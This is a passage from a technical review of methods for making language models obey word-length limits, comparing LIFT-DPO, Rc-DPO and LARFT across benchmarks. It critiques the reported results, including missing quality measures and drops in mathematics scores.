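The Llama 2 base model trained with standard DPO broke almost every limit at the shortest setting, and R-DPO's violation rate rose similarly as the limits shortened. (The paper's text puts the DPO model's violation rate below 50% at full-length limits, but the table gives 65.8%. R-DPO is the one that starts at 45%.) With LIFT-DPO, violations stayed below 10% at every setting. On MT-Bench-LI they stayed below 20%, while both other methods exceeded 80% once the factor scaling the limits dropped below 0.6.

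The model met limits of around 18 words but averaged 151 words at full-length limits, so it can't have been writing to a single habitual length. This is the best evidence that it uses the number in the prompt.

However, an answer can obey such a limit without being useful. In the handwriting example, the trained Llama 3 8B Instruct model's whole answer under a limit of 20 words is "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" It contains no advice, though there was room for a tip or two. Under a limit of 40, the model suggests practising regularly, watching posture and grip, and trying guidelines or a light box, but both answers count equally as successes in the violation rate.

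A length-instructed win rate could have detected an empty answer, but Yuan and colleagues report none for the shortened limits. The benchmark's baseline could not serve as the opponent because it is exactly as long as the original limit and so exceeds any shorter one. They do report a length-controlled win rate for the LIFT-DPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which ranged from 23% to 29% as they varied the factor. That score estimates the result at equal length, so it is a poor guide to whether a very short answer was helpful.

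### Mathematics and minimum lengths

GSM8K is a set of mathematics word problems with written solutions. Yuan and colleagues took the length of each reference solution, multiplied it by factors from 0.1 to 0.9, and used the result as the limit. The LIFT-DPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct never broke a limit, while the original model sometimes did.

Yuan and colleagues do not report accuracy, the most important result. A model that answered every problem with a wrong number would also have scored zero violations. If a reference solution has 50 words, the smallest factor allows five, enough to state an answer but not to work it out. Language models often do better when they write out the steps, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that longer answers may benefit from the extra computation.

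The researchers also applied LIFT to minimum lengths, using prompts that ask for "at least" a given number of words. On AlpacaEval prompts with such a minimum, Llama 3 8B Instruct fell short 18.0% of the time before training, 19.8% after standard DPO and 3.2% after LIFT-DPO. They again measured only how often responses violated the limit. A minimum encourages padding, just as a tight maximum encourages empty answers, so a win rate would have been especially useful. The only quality score they give for this model comes from prompts without a limit.

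### Limits in other words

Yuan and colleagues turned to IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, to see whether obedience survives a change of wording. Of its 541 prompts, 22 set a maximum number of words and 22 a maximum number of sentences, which LIFT never trains for. IFEval checks only whether the answer meets the constraint, so there is again no measure of quality. These are the violation rates for the Llama 3 8B models:

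| Model | Word limits | Sentence limits |
|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 63.6% | 48.5% |
| Base, LIFT-DPO | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| Instruct, DPO | 31.8% | 13.6% |
| Instruct, LIFT-DPO | 25.8% | 9.1% |

The base model improved greatly on both kinds of limit, so at least some of what it learned carries over to other phrasings and even to limits counted in sentences. The evidence for the instruct model is weak because, with 22 prompts, the drop from 13.6% to 9.1% on sentence limits is a difference of one prompt, and the drop on word limits is a little over one. On IFEval's 36 prompts with a minimum word count, the instruct model failed 11 after standard DPO and 7 after training on minimum lengths with LIFT.

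More tests of this kind would be useful, because wording can matter a lot. When Zhan and colleagues replaced "Answer using exactly N words" with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", the success rate of their eleven models fell from 49.5% to 28.9%. Negative phrasing was only partly responsible, since moving the number towards the end of a positive instruction lowered the success rate of nine models from 54.9% to 36.7%. Negative phrasing had less effect when the target was a range of 8 to 12 words, lowering success from 89.4% to 80.6%. A maximum leaves even more room, so LIFT-DPO models may be less sensitive to rewording than these figures suggest. But AlpacaEval-LI tests models with the same instruction sentence that LIFT trains them on, so a violation rate of 3% or 7% is likely to be a best case for users who put the limit in their own words.

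## Answer quality, a reworked method and later approaches

Most prompts state no word limit, so LIFT-DPO would be a poor trade-off if it made ordinary answers worse. Yuan and colleagues' results on such prompts are mixed, although they write that their models show "no performance degradation".

### Prompts without limits

They compared LIFT-DPO with standard DPO on the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, where a model judge scores each answer out of ten. Each cell below gives the standard DPO figure, then the LIFT-DPO figure.

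| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean words (AlpacaEval 2) | MT-Bench, overall | MT-Bench, maths, coding and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base | 13.1% → 15.4% | 8.6% → 9.9% | 211 → 220 | 7.45 → 7.54 | 5.30 → 4.77 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 23.3% → 20.5% | 12.6% → 12.9% | 218 → 242 | 7.58 → 7.45 | 5.03 → 4.70 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 13.9% → 15.7% | 7.8% → 7.2% | 188 → 158 | 7.11 → 6.99 | 4.90 → 4.40 |
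| Llama 3 8B instruct | 26.3% → 26.5% | 25.8% → 22.7% | 308 → 285 | 8.38 → 8.32 | 6.30 → 6.27 |

The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result at equal length, rose for three models and fell by 2.8 points for the Llama 2 chat model. The raw win rate rose for both Llama 2 models and fell for both Llama 3 models. In their discussion, Yuan and colleagues cite the raw rate for the Llama 2 chat model and the length-controlled rate for the Llama 3 models, in each case the rate that rose.

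For all four models, the raw rate rose when answers got longer and fell when they got shorter, as we would expect from a judge with a length bias. The 3.1-point drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct is therefore less worrying, since its answers also became shorter. The chat model's result looks worse, because its small raw gain came with answers 24 words longer and disappeared after the correction.

Changing only the stated limit moved one LIFT-DPO model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, which Yuan and colleagues take as proof that the score can still be manipulated. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer often leaves out something useful. Either way, changing the length of a model's answers can shift this score by more than any difference in the table, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence. The gain of 0.2 points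 for Llama 3 8B Instruct is too small to mean anything, and if the base models' gains of about two points count in LIFT-DPO's favour, the chat model's loss counts against it.

Scores on mathematics, coding and reasoning, shown in the last column, fell for all four models, by a third of a point to half a point for three of them. This is the most consistent sign that the training made answers worse, but Yuan and colleagues don't discuss it. (Their table swaps the two MT-Bench subscores for Llama 3 8B base; only the order used here reproduces the overall score.) Shorter working may explain part of the drop but not all of it, because the Llama 2 base model's MT-Bench answers grew from 189 words to 275 while its score fell. Some of the drop may also be due to chance, since the column covers only 30 questions and Yuan and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

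### Do flipped pairs teach length at the expense of meaning?

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Cai and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that flipped pairs reward responses people ranked lower. If the 200-word response is correct and the 80-word one contains a factual error, a 120-word limit makes the training data favour the incorrect response, and nothing in the pair indicates that length was the reason.

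LIFT keeps the human ranking in the other two pairs with those responses, so the model can still learn which content people prefer regardless of the limit, but the training signal is weaker.

Cai and colleagues tested the objection with LIFT-plus, which sets minimum lengths by changing "or less" to "or more" in the instruction. If the minimum falls between the lengths of the two responses, the longer one wins. Each original pair therefore produces exactly one flipped pair, using a maximum if the original winner was longer and a minimum if it was shorter.

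They then trained reward models on several versions of this data and ran two tests on them. For the quality test, GPT-4o rewrote existing pairs so that the better response was longer in one copy and shorter in the other, which stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the longer response. Twenty volunteers checked a sample and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. The length test used two rewordings of the same answer, only one of which obeyed the stated limit.

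All the reward models trained with separating limits did well on the length test, at 85% to 95%, against roughly 50% for models trained on the original pairs alone. These are their scores on the quality test:

| Reward model | Original pairs only | Plus flipped pairs | Plus unflipped pairs | Plus unflipped pairs, prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B base | 59.1% | 58.8% | 59.4% | 58.3% |
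| Qwen2 1.5B instruct | 60.8% | 60.1% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 59.0% | 51.3% | 57.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 55.6% | 60.1% | 56.7% | 58.0% |

Flipping does not appear to be the main problem. Flipped pairs gave lower scores than unflipped pairs for three models, clearly so for two, but for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct they gave the best score of all. The lowest score in the table came from data without any flipped pairs, in which the limit stood before the words "empty prompt". Training a model to judge length can apparently make it less sensitive to content even when no human ranking is reversed.

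There is decent evidence that LIFT-style data can harm a reward model's judgment of content, and weaker evidence that flipped pairs are the cause. During training, accuracy on the length test rose quickly, while accuracy on the quality test improved at first and then declined. When Cai and colleagues switched to HH-RLHF, a different preference dataset, all three models scored lower on quality when trained on the full LIFT-plus data than on the original pairs, by 0.6, 5.1 and 4.8 points.

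### Comparing prompts instead of responses

Their alternative, response-conditioned DPO (Rc-DPO), never asks the model to prefer a response that people ranked lower. It holds the response fixed and compares two prompts. Each original pair gives two comparisons:

- The preferred response $y_w$ suits the original prompt $x$ better than $x^-$, the same prompt with a limit that $y_w$ breaks.
- The rejected response $y_l$ suits $x^+$, the prompt with a limit that $y_l$ satisfies, better than the original prompt $x$.

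The model learns that adding a 120-word limit to the prompt makes the 200-word winner a worse fit for the question and the 80-word loser a better one. Treating the short answer as a better fit is partly a convention, since adding a limit doesn't improve an answer that was already short.

Ordinary DPO can't use such comparisons directly. Its derivation relies on the term $Z(x)$ cancelling, which happens only when both responses answer the same prompt. Cai and colleagues repeat the derivation with the roles reversed, as if the model were choosing a prompt to go with a given response. The corresponding term then depends only on the response, and cancels because both sides of the comparison share it. With $\pi(x,y)$ as the probability of the prompt and response together, and

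$$g(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y)}$$

the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rc-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta g(x,y_w)-\beta g(x^-,y_w)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta g(x^+,y_l)-\beta g(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Training combines these comparisons with the original preference pairs. Both halves of the loss are needed because a model trained with only the first can learn that any limit makes a response worse, and a model trained with only the second can learn that any limit makes it better. When Cai and colleagues removed either half from the reward-model version of the method, accuracy on the length test fell below 50%. With both halves, the reward models scored 70% to 73% on the quality test, versus 54% to 61% for models trained only on the original pairs.

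LIFT directly trains the model to prefer an 80-word answer to a 200-word one when the limit is 120 words. Rc-DPO raises the short answer's score under that limit and lowers the long one's, but its loss doesn't compare the two, so the long answer may still score higher.

### What the comparison found

Cai and colleagues trained four models with each method and had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with its answers before DPO. The quality win ratio is the share of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts on which the trained model won. Ties don't count as wins, so a ratio below 50% doesn't by itself mean that training made the model worse. Mean response length in words is in brackets.

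| Model | Standard DPO | LIFT-plus | R-DPO | Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 33.5% (517) | 31.7% (184) | 40.4% (583) | 45.4% (208) |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct | 28.4% (261) | 25.7% (196) | 34.2% (235) | 44.6% (228) |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 46.3% (436) | 40.2% (158) | 49.1% (466) | 58.1% (202) |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 42.5% (248) | 47.9% (154) | 42.6% (216) | 64.3% (205) |

Rc-DPO won most often on every model, beating the next best method by 5 to 16 points. LIFT-plus did worse than standard DPO on three models and better on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where it also beat R-DPO.

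R-DPO produced longer answers than standard DPO for both base models, which looks odd for a method that penalizes length. The sign error in the published R-DPO formula would have this effect if Cai and colleagues followed it as printed, but the instruct models' answers became shorter, so the cause is unclear.

The contrast is much larger when the prompt states a maximum length. This table gives the share of AlpacaEval-LI limits that each model obeyed, again with mean length in brackets. The limits average 180 words.

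| Model | Standard DPO | LIFT-plus | R-DPO | Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 5.7% (544) | 86.8% (107) | 8.4% (637) | 82.0% (177) |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct | 89.7% (137) | 100% (24) | 90.9% (131) | 100% (108) |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 13.6% (424) | 98.8% (7) | 27.7% (519) | 94.5% (119) |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 87.7% (150) | 100% (35) | 87.0% (151) | 100% (90) |

On the base models, LIFT-plus obeyed word limits slightly more often than Rc-DPO, but its answers were much worse. They won between 0.3% and 3.0% of comparisons, while Rc-DPO's won 44% to 65%. An overlong answer can win these comparisons, so the figures are not comparable with the length-instructed win rate. When given a minimum length instead, the LIFT-plus base models wrote very long answers, averaging 550 and 664 words, and won less than 10% of comparisons.

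This result is only partly evidence against LIFT. The LIFT-DPO models that Yuan and colleagues trained did not collapse into seven-word answers, perhaps because of how they selected checkpoints. Cai and colleagues trained every model for a fixed five passes, so some of the failure may come from the training schedule rather than the preference pairs. They also added minimum lengths to the data and did not test the original LIFT recipe alongside Rc-DPO.

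The judge also complicates the results, because Cai and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to value conciseness, which works against the long answers from standard DPO and R-DPO. That instruction can't explain Rc-DPO's lead over LIFT-plus, whose answers were even shorter than Rc-DPO's. In the May 2025 version of the paper, no model had more than 8 billion parameters, whereas two of the four that Yuan and colleagues trained had 70 billion. Rc-DPO is a promising repair, but there is no comparison with the original LIFT-DPO on the same models with the same checkpoint selection, which would settle the matter.

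### Maximum lengths and exact lengths

All these methods mainly target limits that an answer may fall short of. Exact lengths are much harder. LIFEBench, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, used to test 26 models, combines 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of instruction: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". For exact targets, the score depends on the relative deviation $d$, the difference between actual and requested length divided by the requested length:

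$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5d} & \text{if } d<0\\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{if } d\ge 0\end{cases}$$

An answer 10% too long scores 82, and one 10% too short scores 61. The designers penalize overruns less because a user can delete extra text.

All 26 models scored higher on maximum lengths than any model did on exact lengths. The lowest score on maximum lengths was 79.7, while the highest on exact lengths was 75.4, by OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o scored 97.0 on maximum lengths and 49.1 on exact lengths, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 82.3 and 38.1.

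GPT-4o's score of 97 for maximum lengths and its 39% violation rate on AlpacaEval-LI are compatible but not interchangeable. The score is graded in a similar way to the one for exact lengths, so an answer slightly over the limit loses only a little credit, whereas the violation rate counts it as a complete failure. A score of 97 therefore does not mean that GPT-4o broke 3% of the limits. Many of the limits behind that score are also easy to meet, since few answers run to 4,096 words unless the user asks for it, while AlpacaEval-LI has no such generous limits.

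### Rewarding the model's own answers

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to models' inability to count accurately the words they had written. In March 2026, an overlapping team took up that problem in *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which combines a reward for hitting the requested length with practice at counting words. LARFT trains on the model's own responses rather than a fixed set of human-written ones, as LIFT does, so it can correct the model's habits as they change.

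For each prompt the model writes four answers. A program counts the words $L$ in each and compares them with the target $c$:

$$R=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|L-c|}{c}\right)$$

If the target is 100 words, answers of 60, 90, 100 and 150 words earn 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.5. Training makes answers that score above the group's average, here 0.75, more probable and the rest less probable. Because the reward falls on both sides of the target, it discourages the collapse that Cai and colleagues saw. A seven-word answer to a request for 180 words earns 0.04. The reward doesn't measure quality, so training relies on a small penalty for drifting from the original model and a filter against repetitive text to keep the answers sensible.

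This comparison within a group reinforces the least bad answer even when all four are far too long. LARFT therefore reuses each answer in a second task, where the model reads its own text followed by an instruction to count the words, and learns to give the correct number. The counting task starts with a small weight in the loss, which falls to zero along a cosine curve, so that by the end the model is trained only on writing to the required length.

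The table gives length scores on LIFEBench, restricted to targets below 4,000 words, and accuracy on GSM8K, the mathematics word problems.

| Model | Length score before training | Length reward alone | LARFT | GSM8K, before → after LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 76.2% → 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 83.7% → 84.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 77.3% → 74.8% |
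| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 | 82.5% → 74.5% |

Practising counting alone barely changed the models' length scores. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 46.0 to 46.8, and the small Llama model's fell slightly. But when Zhang and colleagues then applied the length reward, these models gained 3.9 points more on average than models that had not practised counting, and training on both tasks at once added another 3.0. Supervised fine-tuning on answers of the right length lowered all four models' scores, to as low as 26.9 for the smaller Qwen model. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that supervised fine-tuning alone left about half the limits broken. Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason similar to theirs, that this kind of training includes no negative examples.

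Quality scores for long answers rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points on three models and fell by half a point on Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues report a largest drop of 2.02 points across three general tests, including the mathematics test GSM8K, but in their own results Llama 3.1 8B lost eight points on GSM8K. The length reward alone lowered the score by about as much, so the counting task is probably not responsible. Together with the MT-Bench scores for LIFT-DPO, this drop is a reason to check mathematics after any training for length.

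The evidence so far does not show that LARFT should replace LIFT-DPO, because Zhang and colleagues did not include LIFT-DPO in their comparison. The two methods also have different aims. Someone who asks for at most 300 words may be happy with 120, but that answer would receive a LARFT reward of 0.4.

### Control during generation, and newer models

Length control can also happen while the model writes. Zhang and colleagues briefly describe a technique that inserts placeholder tokens during generation to steer the answer towards its target length. They note that special length markers often slow generation and work less well for long texts, but they did not test any method that intervenes only at this stage. For a simple maximum, an application could also count the words itself and request a shorter draft when necessary, which would mean generating some answers twice.

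It is unclear how much today's models need any of these methods. The newest models in LIFEBench date from the first half of 2025. Zhan and colleagues tested more recent ones, but only on exact counts and ranges of up to 12 words. Neither study measures how often a model released in 2026 breaks a limit of the kind AlpacaEval-LI sets, so the high violation rates of the GPT-4 models and Claude 3 Opus may not apply to their successors.
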